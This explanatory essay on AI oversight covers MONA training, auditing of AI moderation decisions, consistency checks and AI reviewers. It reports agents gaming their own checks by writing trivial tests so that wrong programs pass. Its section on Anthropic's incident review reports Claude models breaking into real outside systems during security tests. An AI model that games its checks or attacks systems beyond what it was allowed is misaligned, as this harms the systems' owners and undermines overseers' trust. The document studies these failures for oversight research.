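Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the discounted sum of its rewards, from the present step to the end of the task:

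r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ is the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 81% of its value. An agent trained this way can learn to accept less reward now in return for more later, which allows it to plan but also to set up a hack.

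MONA replaces all the future rewards with the overseer's opinion:

r_I + r_A

The first term, r_I, is the immediate reward for the step. The second, r_A, is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but training encourages only steps whose value the overseer can see.

Developers can also add step scores to the rewards summed in ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this does not prevent hacking, because the agent learns to take steps that look good and also lead to a high reward later.

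### An agent that writes its own tests

In one experiment, an agent based on the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to solve short programming problems. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output, and then wrote the program. A fixed copy of the language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length, so the agent could influence the standard for judging its own work.

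The loophole is to write tests that are correct but trivial. Ignoring discounting and the length penalty, suppose a set of ten correct tests earns 0.1, however easy the tests are. Varied tests catch some of the program's mistakes, so it passes seven and earns another 0.7, for a total of 0.8. Trivial tests catch none, so the program passes all ten and earns another 1.0, for a total of 1.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore pushes the agent towards trivial tests. Under MONA, only the first step's reward counts when the agent learns to write tests. That reward is 0.1 in both cases, so the agent gains nothing by making the tests trivial.

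Farquhar and colleagues trained the agent ten times with each method, using the same rewards. They told the agent to behave like a bad programmer, because the underlying model was already too good at such problems for training to improve it. At first both methods produced better programs. After about 500 training steps, the agents trained in the ordinary way were exploiting the loophole. On a problem about sorting a list of numbers, one wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a program that passed every test by returning the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program for the same problem sorted the list.

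The ordinary agents earned more reward in training, but the MONA agents did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. A developer who watched only the training reward would have chosen the wrong agent. Both kinds of agent tried out hacks during training, but only the ordinary method rewarded the first step for what it made possible in the second.

The overseer in this experiment never had to notice that the tests were trivial, which is MONA's main appeal. But the overseer's approval did not favour thorough tests. The MONA agent seems to have written reasonable tests because the underlying model already tended to write them. If the model had tended to write worse tests, the overseer would probably have had to reward coverage as well.

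The other two experiments, on loan decisions and a simple grid puzzle, also produced multi-step hacks under ordinary training but not under MONA. The researchers deliberately built an incentive to hack into all three tasks, so the results show that MONA can remove such an incentive, but not how often one would arise in practice.

### Why approval must come before the result

Courts and doctors try to ignore results because a good decision can turn out badly through bad luck. An overseer using MONA has another reason to ignore them: the agent can influence them. Suppose the overseer approves the agent's tests only after seeing how well the program did on them. Trivial tests then earn high approval, so r_A restores the reward that MONA had removed from the first step. The agent can learn the hack even though it is trained to optimize only one step ahead.

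In one version of their loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed model finish the task after the agent's first step and used the result as the approval, instead of asking a model to judge that step. Reward hacking returned with this form of approval.

Approval can depend on results to different degrees. The safest overseer approves a step only if it would help with a plan that they could carry out themselves. This is very restrictive, so Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers will often do better by predicting how useful a step will be, without seeing what the agent does next. Overseers can take as long as they like to make this prediction, and could commission a research project or open a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But traders want to predict the agent's reward, and may not care whether the agent earns it honestly. Approval depends more on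 results if the overseer runs the plan in a simulator and approves whatever works there. It depends on them most if the overseer lets the agent finish the task for real and adds up the rewards, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Overseers still need to learn from results across many decisions, as the manager at Wave did. This is riskier with an AI agent. If overseers approve more of whatever scored well last year, the agent's past hacks could influence what they approve this year. Learning from decisions the agent had no part in would reduce this risk.

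### Good decisions that nobody can follow

MONA does not stop an agent from winning undeserved approval for a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected output without solving the problem. In other tasks, it might persuade the overseer that a bad step is good. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and combining MONA with methods that deal with one-step hacks. They also warn that an agent might still carry out a multi-step hack. MONA removes the reward for doing so, but the agent could have picked up the tendency elsewhere.

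MONA also excludes some very good decisions. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the AI program AlphaGo played a 37th move that looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only afterwards that it was brilliant. AlphaGo could learn such moves because the rules of Go settle who has won, so nobody had to approve each move. An overseer judging move 37 in advance would have given it low approval, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it.

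No competent player could have justified move 37 beforehand, so it lay outside the defensible range, and refusing it would not strictly have been a false rejection. An overseer who applied the same standard more carefully would still have refused it. To accept such moves, the overseer would have to understand more about the game, perhaps with the kind of AI tools that Ought wanted to give the business supervisor. People also won't find out what they have missed if training never produces the move.

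An agent trained with MONA can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained agent will do at least as well as its overseer if the overseer accurately estimates, for each possible step, how well they themselves could finish the task from there. The agent always takes the step with the highest rating, which the overseer might not have thought of alone. Such an agent could beat its overseers at Go, but only with moves whose value they could recognise.

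The proof depends on accurate approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the grid puzzle to test less accurate approval. In data released with the original experiment, ordinary training led to hacking 91.5% of the time. MONA with perfect approval led to none, and the agent did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with simple models that had learned to recognise intended behaviour and hacking. The best of these produced no hacking, but intended behaviour fell to 11.9%. The trial was small, with mostly single runs and at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that fails at nearly everything also has little opportunity to hack, so the result does not show that weak oversight is safe.

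Whether to give up good decisions that nobody can understand depends on how much harm the bad ones could do. If a bad plan would do nine times as much harm as a good plan would do good, allowing plans the overseer cannot understand is worthwhile only if more than 90% of them are good. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the AI systems of the time, and advised developers to monitor those systems more closely instead. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. Penalising an agent whenever a weak monitor catches it can make matters worse, because the failures that remain are the ones the monitor cannot detect. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic.

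## Can a defensible range be defined and measured for AI decisions?

An overseer who approves an AI agent's steps, like a judge or a panel of doctors, needs some idea of where the defensible range ends. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), two Reddit employees, tried to measure that range. They audited more than 193,000 decisions in which an AI system chose whether to approve or remove a post, none of which took effect on the site. Reddit, whose discussion communities rely on volunteer moderators, suits this kind of study because it has written rules, some for the whole site and some for each community.

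### Three levels and two indices

Developers usually score a moderation system by how often it agrees with human moderators. O'Herlihy and Català think this is misleading when the rules allow more than one decision. If the rules support either removing or approving a post, and the moderator removed it, a system that approves it loses marks for a defensible choice. They call this the "Agreement Trap".

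Instead, they have a second AI model, the auditor, check each decision against the rules. The auditor reads the post, the rules, the community's past decisions and the system's choice. It doesn't have to work out what it would have done itself. It explains its reasoning, cites a rule, notes whether the rules could also support the opposite decision, and then assigns one of three levels:

- *robustly defensible*: a rule directly and clearly authorises the decision;
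- *plausibly defensible*: the rules are ambiguous about this post but could reasonably support the decision;
- *indefensible*: no rule authorises the decision, the post complies with the rule cited against it, or the reasoning relies on ideas that appear nowhere in the rules.

Two indices summarise the results:

Defensibility Index = (robustly defensible + plausibly defensible decisions) / all decisions

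Ambiguity Index = decisions whose opposite the rules could also support / all decisions

Suppose the auditor reviews 100 decisions from one community and finds 80 robustly defensible, 12 plausibly defensible and 8 indefensible. The Defensibility Index is (80 + 12) / 100, or 92%. Suppose it also finds that the rules could support the opposite decision in 2 of the robustly defensible cases, 7 of the plausibly defensible ones and 7 of the indefensible ones. The Ambiguity Index is then (2 + 7 + 7) / 100, or 16%. O'Herlihy and Català would let an AI system act without human review only in communities where the Defensibility Index is at least 90% and the Ambiguity Index is at most 15%, so this community would miss the ambiguity limit by one percentage point.

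The 7 indefensible decisions in that example point to a flaw in the Ambiguity Index. If removing a post was indefensible, the rules presumably support leaving it up, so the auditor will mark the opposite decision as supported. The index then counts the case as ambiguous, even though only one decision is defensible. In the study, the auditor marked the opposite decision as supported for roughly 86% to 90% of indefensible decisions. These cases account for about three-tenths of the ambiguity it found when it re-audited a random sample. A cleaner method would audit both possible decisions about each post and call the case ambiguous only if both passed.

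### How much of the gap is real?

In a random sample of 26,902 decisions, the AI system's agreement with moderators, measured by the standard F1 score, was 45.7%, while its Defensibility Index was 92.3%. In a second sample with more contested cases, the figures were 54.3% and 87.3%. O'Herlihy and Català present these gaps of about 47 and 33 percentage points as their central result, and as the penalty the system receives for following the rules.

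Part of the gap is built in, because the two numbers measure different things. F1 ignores every post that both the moderators and the system approved:

F1 = 2 × posts both removed / (posts moderators removed + posts the system removed)

Suppose moderators remove 100 of 1,000 posts and the system also removes 100, but only 50 are the same posts. F1 is 2 × 50 / 200, or 50%. Yet the system and the moderators agree on 900 posts, because they removed the same 50 and approved the same 850. If the moderators were always right and every disagreement were indefensible, the Defensibility Index would still be 90%, 40 points above F1, even though F1 had not penalized any defensible decisions.

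Plain agreement is a fairer comparison. In the second sample, the system and the moderators agreed on 66% of decisions (they disagreed on 6,760 of 19,899). The Defensibility Index was about 21 points higher than this agreement rate, instead of 33.

The auditor judged about 80% of the system's apparent misses, the posts that it approved and moderators removed, to be defensible approvals. But approvals are easy to defend under rules that mostly forbid things, because they need only the absence of a clear violation. Some moderators may also have been enforcing unwritten customs. The auditor also found that in about 6% of decisions, the system and the moderators agreed on an outcome that the rules did not support.

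Other research supports the basic criticism of agreement scores. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examined rating tasks in which an item can have several correct ratings. Researchers commonly choose an AI judge by comparing its ratings with a single "gold" answer for each item. The judge chosen this way performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

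### What happens when the rules are more detailed?

The best experiment in the Reddit study used AskReddit, a large community whose moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade. The auditor reviewed the same 37,286 decisions three times, with a more detailed version of the rules each time.

| Rules the auditor saw | Defensibility Index | Ambiguity Index |
|---|---|---|
| Headings only | 97.4% | 18.2% |
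| Headings and short descriptions | 98.0% | 8.8% |
| Full text with examples and exceptions | 98.1% | 7.4% |

Ambiguity fell by more than half, mostly because of the added short descriptions. For removals alone, it fell from 32.0% to 10.2%. The share of defensible decisions hardly changed. Given only the headings, the auditor could usually identify that a decision was allowed but often couldn't rule out the opposite decision.

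The defensible range therefore depends on the rules as well as on the case. A city that explained what it meant by "the most urgent" bridge would narrow the range before the AI system chose anything. That would make the overseer's job easier, but a narrower range isn't always better. O'Herlihy and Català say that Reddit deliberately keeps its rules broad to cover situations nobody foresaw.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) show in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that the same broad rule can support opposite decisions. They asked GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. After a passenger said the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, the model locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe. It later let them out because keeping them there might do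 more harm. The researchers also tested a panel of AI judges on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. The judges agreed more often about whether a response broke a rule after the researchers rewrote the ambiguous rules.

### Can the auditor be trusted?

Both Reddit indices depend on the auditor, a small Google model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A lenient auditor would give almost any system a high Defensibility Index. O'Herlihy and Català anticipate the objection that the method is circular and offer several replies.

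If the auditor simply preferred the system's decisions, the Defensibility Index would go up, and the paper reports a high index. One of the paper's replies seems to get this backwards, arguing that such a preference would make the index low. An appendix describes using the same Gemini model as both decision-maker and auditor, which makes favouritism more likely.

The AskReddit experiment is better evidence that the auditor took the rules into account, because its answers changed when the rules changed. But an auditor can read the rules carefully and still be too generous.

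To test the auditor against people, O'Herlihy and Català had 121 respondents rate 30 decisions. The correlation with the auditor's ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean that both ranked the decisions identically. With only 30 decisions, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.8. A correlation also can't show whether the auditor and the respondents used the same cutoff between defensible and indefensible. In signal detection terms, the test provides some evidence about the auditor's sensitivity but little about its threshold, and the Defensibility Index depends heavily on the threshold.

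The auditor did not always give the same verdict on the same case. It reviewed 100 contested cases 1,000 times each, and in 44 of them it called the decision indefensible in more than 10% but fewer than 90% of the reviews. Half of the 100 cases had been chosen because the auditor's verdict had changed before, but 13 of the 44 came from the other half, where its verdict had seemed stable. Using a different auditor could also change the results. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three AI models checked 5,000 responses against OpenAI's written rules for its models. One flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic and another 35.5%.

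Some of the Reddit study's figures also conflict. O'Herlihy and Català report that automating only the communities that meet both thresholds would cover 78.6% of decisions and reduce risk by 64.9%. But they also say the share of indefensible decisions would fall from 5.66% to 2.72%, a reduction of 52%. Some reduction is guaranteed because they used the same audits to select the communities and to score them. When they tested the safeguards with deliberately bad justifications, stretched readings of vague rules often passed, but the paper gives the number that passed as 23 of 77 in one place and 39 of 77 in another. The three levels usefully define the defensible range, but the percentages are much less reliable.

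### Measuring disagreement directly

Another approach is to ask many people and see how much they disagree. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask a varied group whether a rule permits each of a set of cases. In simplified form, if *x* is the share who say yes, the disagreement about one case is

4*x*(1 − *x*)

If 15 of 30 people say yes, *x* is 0.5 and the score is 1, the maximum. If 27 say yes, the score is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.36. If everyone agrees, the score is 0. The rule's ambiguity is the average score over all the cases.

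Hiring 30 people for every rule is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also had an AI model simulate 30 people with different backgrounds and concerns. On 20 policies about speech at universities, the simulated scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with scores from real people. Asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity directly worked worse. For policies designed to look clearer or vaguer than they were, the direct ratings were in nearly the reverse of the intended order. That result is a reason to test rules on concrete cases, as the Reddit auditor did.

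Moderators' disputes provide a check that doesn't depend on an AI model. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators had disputed about 14% of cases. This is not far from the 18.3% ambiguity that the auditor found in its random sample, although the communities and definitions differ.

Disagreement is still an imperfect guide to the defensible range. Two moderators may disagree because one of them misread the post. The wide gaps between US immigration judges probably didn't all come from reasonable disagreement. People can also agree on something indefensible, as the Washington court thought eye specialists did with glaucoma tests.

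### Finding errors without knowing the answer

An overseer can catch some errors without knowing where the defensible range ends. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for questions whose correct answers must be consistent with each other, even if nobody knows the answers. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, the overseer can tell before the tournament starts that at least one forecast is wrong.

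Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give an example from an election. A forecaster says that a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Every win by 5% is also a win by 1%, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. An obvious repair is to set both to 45%. Whether that helps depends on the true probabilities:

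| True probabilities | Errors before the repair | Errors after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 10 and 10 points | 5 and 5 points |
| 40% and 30% | 0 and 20 points | 5 and 15 points |

In the second row, the repair spoils a forecast that was exactly right. The check shows that something is wrong, but not which forecast to change.

The same idea works for decisions. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after changing the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was made worse. We can see that this makes no sense without knowing the right bail decision. The city could test its system by editing the inspection file to show a longer crack in Ferry's girder. If the system chose Ferry before the edit and Mill after it, no sensible way of weighing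 the evidence would explain both choices.

These checks can expose errors even in systems far better than their overseers. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, by rotating or mirroring positions without pawns. This doesn't change who should win, but the program's estimate of the winning chances occasionally changed drastically. Even a beginner could see that at least one of the two estimates was wrong. Such failures were rare, though, and overseers may have to search harder for them as systems improve.

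Overseers can also apply the checks to AI judges. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts on single rules with its verdict on the whole set. A judge that finds that an answer breaks one rule must also find that the answer fails the whole set.

Newer systems still fail some checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models handled mutually exclusive and nested events correctly. But when Yuan and colleagues asked related questions separately, they found violations in a forecaster that used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and web search.

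### Why consistency is not enough

Consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues found this across all the forecasters they tested in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), although some checks predicted accuracy much better than others. They then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It improved on the checks they had targeted, but not on other checks, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Yuan and colleagues tried one method that removed every violation they measured but made the forecasts' error score 4% worse.

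The researchers' own method, which used the reasons behind the forecasts, did better. They trained a model to revise related forecasts together, based on the evidence and reasoning for them. It cut violations by 82% to 90% and improved the error score by 9.3%, compared with only 2.7% without the reasoning. A contradiction between forecasts showed that at least one was wrong, and the reasoning helped identify what to change.

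A system can be perfectly consistent and still unreasonable. Suppose it always chooses to repair the bridge whose name comes last in the alphabet. It will choose Park every time, no matter how the city words the request or what the inspectors write about the other bridges, so it will pass every check that compares its choices with each other.

A decision can fail a check and still be reasonable. If the system picks the Mill bridge for repair on Monday and the Ferry bridge on Tuesday from the same file, it has treated identical cases differently, but both choices are within the defensible range. This inconsistency matters little for one bridge repair, but much more for two asylum applicants with the same story, who can fairly object if one is accepted and the other refused.

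### Judging a model by the evidence it had

Sometimes an overseer has no index to consult and has to judge the conduct itself. Anthropic did this in September 2026 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, after several of its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The outcome was plainly bad, so the company had to decide whether the models had made an excusable mistake.

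In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. In September it revised that judgment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote. It also asked whether the evidence had justified believing that the targets were simulated.

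Researchers showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from an incident involving the model. The copies took 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system, while the model had clearly done so only 1% of the time during the incident. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue with its task, and called the model's assessment "negligent" because it never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

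The copies played much the same role as doctors who testify about what a competent colleague would have done. But the copies saw each piece of evidence without what came before it, including the assurance that there was no internet access. A reasonable decision-maker would have given that assurance some weight, so part of the gap between 79% and 1% may reflect justified trust in the instructions.

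Trust is unlikely to explain all of it. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one point in the incident, clearer signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. It abandoned its original course only when told outright in a message that the system was on the public internet.

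Anthropic judged the models differently even though all of them had broken into real systems. It was most critical of Claude Mythos 5. An internal research model had at least investigated whether the internet was real, though it reached the wrong conclusion. It stopped after recognising a real company, but this seems to have been partly luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Claude Opus 4.7 understood that its target was real but assumed, without checking, that the test allowed the attack. Anthropic considered that reckless, but found that the model became much less likely to attack when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

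Like Canadian courts, the reviewers could reach these judgments without defining the full range of acceptable conduct. But they knew what harm had followed, so outcome bias could have made them harsher. They also had a reason to be lenient, because Anthropic was reviewing its own models. Anthropic describes its ratings as subjective and says it relied heavily on AI models to classify the evidence. It has given METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to the transcripts and its staff for an independent investigation.

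## Can AI models judge what is reasonable?

AI models did much of the judging in both the Reddit study and Anthropic's investigation. At five minutes a decision, one person working full time would need about eight years to review the 193,000 decisions in the Reddit study. Companies already use AI models to review other models' code, moderation decisions and compliance work. Chen and colleagues say companies have to do this because AI systems produce work much faster than people can check it. Using AI reviewers helps only if they have a sound idea of what is reasonable.

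### What people mean by "reasonable"

In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) studied how ordinary people use the word by asking 217 of them about 13 quantities that matter in law, such as how long a suspect waits for a criminal trial. Some people estimated the average wait, some the ideal wait and others a reasonable one. Their mean answers were 17 weeks for the average, 7 for the ideal and 10 for a legally reasonable wait. The legally reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal on 11 of the 13 questions, compared with about four expected by chance. Tobia concludes that people combine what is usual with what is desirable.

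Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, repeated the study with 2,351 people in ten countries. Italians thought 20 loud events a year were reasonable at a football field near homes, which fell between an average of 30 and an ideal of 12. Americans thought 10 were reasonable, between an average of 12 and an ideal of 6. In every country except India, the reasonable amount lay between the average and the ideal, or equalled one of them, on at least 85% of the questions. In India it did so on only 30%, but some of the other Indian answers were also odd, such as an "ideal" share of bullied schoolchildren that was higher than the average share.

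A model that reviews decisions therefore needs to account for what people usually do as well as what would be best. If it compared decisions only with the ideal, it would reject many that most people would accept. These surveys are less informative about decisions that take expertise, such as choosing a bridge to repair, because the range of defensible choices depends on what competent engineers could justify.

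### The right factors, the wrong weights

Rane (2024) suggested that AI models might already have what they need to learn a human sense of reasonableness, but that nobody would know without testing for it. Arbel (2025) ran such a test in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeating three published experiments with AI models in place of people and collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions.

A model that has read law textbooks can recite the test for negligence without sharing ordinary people's sense of what is negligent. Arbel therefore measured how a model's answers changed when he changed one detail of a story. Each answer came from a new session, so the model couldn't compare the versions and infer what he was testing. In half of the trials, he also told the model to play a particular person, such as a 61-year-old married homeowner who leans Democrat.

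The first experiment concerned accidents that someone could have prevented by taking a precaution. In the original study, people blamed that person much more if 90% of others took the precaution than if only 10% did. It made little difference whether the precaution was worth its cost, although legal textbooks emphasise cost.

In the second experiment, a customer buys something only to earn reward points and plans to give the item away. The shop assistant lies to him, either about what the item is or about whether it earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they thought he consented more fully when he was told that lie.

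| Change in the story | Change in people's ratings | Change in models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of others take the precaution, not 10% | +4.98 for negligence | +9.71 |
| The precaution is worth its cost | +1.11 for negligence (could be chance) | +4.41 |
| The lie is about the points, not the item | +0.85 for how much the lie matters | +1.40 |
| The lie is about the points, not the item | +1.04 for consent | +0.35 |

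The negligence scale had 21 points and the other two had seven each. The models' ratings moved in the same direction as people's every time, but by quite different amounts.

In the third experiment, a company charged a customer a $2.99 fee that it had promised not to charge but had included in the fine print. People thought a court would probably enforce the fee, were less sure that the customer had consented to it, and rated it lowest for fairness. All eight models put the three ratings in the same order. Five of them gave ratings closer to those of ordinary people than to those of respondents with legal training, but eight models are too few to rule out chance.

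Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters. He also cannot rule out that the models learned some of the answers in training, since all three original studies had appeared in law journals years earlier. Even if they didn't, a reviewer needs to judge how much each factor matters as well as identify the factors. Most decisions near the edge of the defensible range have factors both for and against them, so a reviewer that exaggerates one factor will misjudge where that range ends.

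### One answer where people give many

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared the amounts that models and people gave in answer to the same 25 questions. They asked 26 models from six companies each question 20 times, and also put the questions to 500 people, about half of whom gave reasonable amounts while the rest gave ideal ones. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers. The researchers found no clear difference between models and people on two questions, including how far a building project may overrun. On the other 23, the answers differed by more than chance would explain, though often not by much.

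The models' answers varied less than people's. Nearly all the models answered that a landlord should give a tenant 24 hours' notice before coming in to make repairs, almost as if it were a fixed rule. That is a sensible answer, and it was also the median in the American part of Tobia and colleagues' survey.

To measure the spread, Patel and colleagues calculated how far a typical answer was from the median. For the price of a permit to demonstrate in a city park, this distance was $75 for people and zero for the models, because most of the models' answers were exactly $50. The researchers report this distance for 22 questions. The models' answers varied less than people's on 13 of them, equally on 4 and more on 5.

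A narrow spread of answers is a fault in a reviewer because a reviewer has to recognise a range of reasonable answers. For example, many people might accept 20 hours' notice from a landlord, but a model that treats 24 hours as the answer could reject it. The model would then be checking for correctness against its own answer instead of checking for reasonableness.

Patel and colleagues did not test whether models make this mistake. They asked for a single number without any reasoning, and a model that replied "24" every time could still accept 20 hours if asked. A better test would show the model notice periods from one hour to a week and ask which were unreasonable. But the results do rule out finding the range of reasonable periods by asking many models for a number, because twenty-six matching answers would look like a consensus even where people disagree.

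### A tilt towards government and companies

When the models' answers differed from people's, they often favoured the authorities or a company. These are the median answers:

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks a suspect waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Minutes a police traffic stop should take | 12 | 15 |
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
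| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Months an employer can stop a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |

Patel and colleagues call this finding preliminary because they had not designed the questions to look for a tilt. Some answers went the other way. The models gave lower figures than people did for what a city could reasonably charge for a permit to demonstrate and for what a builder could reasonably add to the price of a $10,000 contract. Some of the models' answers may also have repeated existing law. US law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone once a removal order is final, which could explain the largest gap in the table. The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of men, white people, older people and graduates than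 to those of other groups.

If the tilt is real, it would matter more in a reviewer than random errors would, because random errors partly cancel out over many decisions, while errors from a tilt keep favouring the same side. If a government used such a model to review another AI system's detention decisions, the model might repeatedly approve 60 days, although most people in the survey would have thought that far too long.

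Most of the models in these two studies date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The stronger models may still show the same tilt and narrow spread, since neither is obviously a failure of reasoning.

### What a detailed account does to an AI reviewer

Reviewers usually see a decision together with an explanation of how the system reached it. These explanations can mislead human reviewers into approving bad decisions, and many people worry that they will mislead AI reviewers just as easily. The restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, discussed earlier to show how a reviewer's threshold can move, tested this concern.

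The experiment had 19 tasks. In one, a customer wanted the best French restaurant in Nashville that was cheap and had good food and service. The reviewing model saw four restaurants, seven extracts from customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation. In one extract, a diner complained about an $80 meal for two. The assistant recommended either a restaurant that met all three requirements or one that was too expensive. The researchers told the reviewing model that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that it should check claims against the evidence.

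Only the presentation varied. The recommendation came with one of four accounts:

- no account at all;
- a four-step summary;
- a walkthrough of every requirement;
- the same walkthrough with an added claim to have double-checked one requirement, which was false whenever the recommendation broke that requirement.

In half the trials, the researchers also labelled each extract with the restaurant it described. Each of the five models judged every combination three times.

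The models rejected between 99.3% and 100% of the flawed recommendations, depending on the account, even when the account falsely claimed to have double-checked the requirement that the restaurant failed. In 98% of the rejections, the models named that requirement.

The harm came from the extra false rejections described earlier, which varied widely between models. The table gives each model's false rejection rate, first with no account and then with the account that included a claim of double-checking.

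| Reviewing model | Extracts without restaurant names | Extracts with restaurant names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | no clear change |

The small increases for the two Claude models, the frontier models in the group, could be due to chance. But these two still rejected more than a fifth of the good recommendations when there were no restaurant names and no account. Chen and colleagues can't say why these two were steadier, because both models come from the same developer and differ from the other three in several ways.

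Chen and colleagues think the models reacted more to the claims of checking than to the length of the account. The longest account was not the one Qwen rejected most often. But the researchers did not test a long account without such claims, so length may still play some part.

When the extracts had no restaurant names, the models said in about 60% of wrong rejections that it was hard to tell which restaurant an extract described. They never gave this reason once the names were added. In about half of the wrong rejections that remained, the models treated a requirement as unmet because no extract confirmed it.

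That habit would be especially damaging in a reasonableness review, because people often have to decide before the evidence is complete. No one can confirm from an inspection report that the crack in Ferry's girder will stay stable for another year. A reviewer that counts "not proven" as "wrong" would therefore reject the choice of Mill, and it could just as easily reject Ferry, because there is no proof that Mill's corrosion can wait.

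Overseers can't rely on a model's confidence to find these mistakes. Qwen reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly approved one. Gemma's averages were 75.6 and 91.3 respectively, so lower confidence can signal a mistake in some models, but it didn't in Qwen, where the signal was most needed.

Chen and colleagues suggest labelling the evidence, which takes almost no effort, and removing or shortening the account before the reviewer sees it. The second remedy works when the reviewer judges only the result, but a reviewer who must also judge the reasons needs to read them. In that case, it might be better to have one model judge the result and another judge the account, which the researchers also propose.

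The near-perfect detection rate came from an easy test, because the disproving evidence was always visible in a handful of extracts and every flaw clearly breached one requirement. The experiment included no cases where evidence was missing or hidden, or where two different recommendations were both defensible.

### When the reviewer shares the blind spot

The researchers also planted the errors themselves. In practice, a reviewing model has to catch another model's errors, and it may be prone to the same ones.

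The earlier overseer catches 80 of the 100 unreasonable decisions in every 1,000 and lets 20 through. Suppose that 40 of the 100 come from a false belief that the decision-making model and the reviewing model share, such as the belief that an ambulance can always take another route. The reviewer approves all 40. It still catches 80% of the other 60, so it lets through 12 of those and 52 in total. A second reviewer with the same false belief and the power to veto would cut the 12 to about 2, but all 40 would still get through.

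There are good reasons to expect models to share errors. Patel and colleagues cite research from 2025 and 2026 in which different companies' models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, and models' responses to creativity tests resembled one another more than people's did. They suggest the causes include overlapping training text from the web and similar designs and training methods. Similar answers are not necessarily wrong, so this is only indirect evidence of shared errors.

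In Arbel's second experiment, all eight models, each from a different developer, rated the degree to which a deceived customer had consented much lower than people did. Arbel suspects that safety training may be responsible, though he did not test this. If people's ratings are the standard, a company that replaced one of these models with another would still have a reviewer that erred in the same direction.

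Using the same model for both jobs adds a further risk. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models tend to rate their own outputs more highly because those outputs are more familiar to them. To guard against this in their own study, they had two AI models sort the reasons for the wrong rejections, including one from outside the group that had produced those reasons. They also discarded a third set of labels because it nearly duplicated another, with a kappa of 0.99, and so was not an independent opinion.

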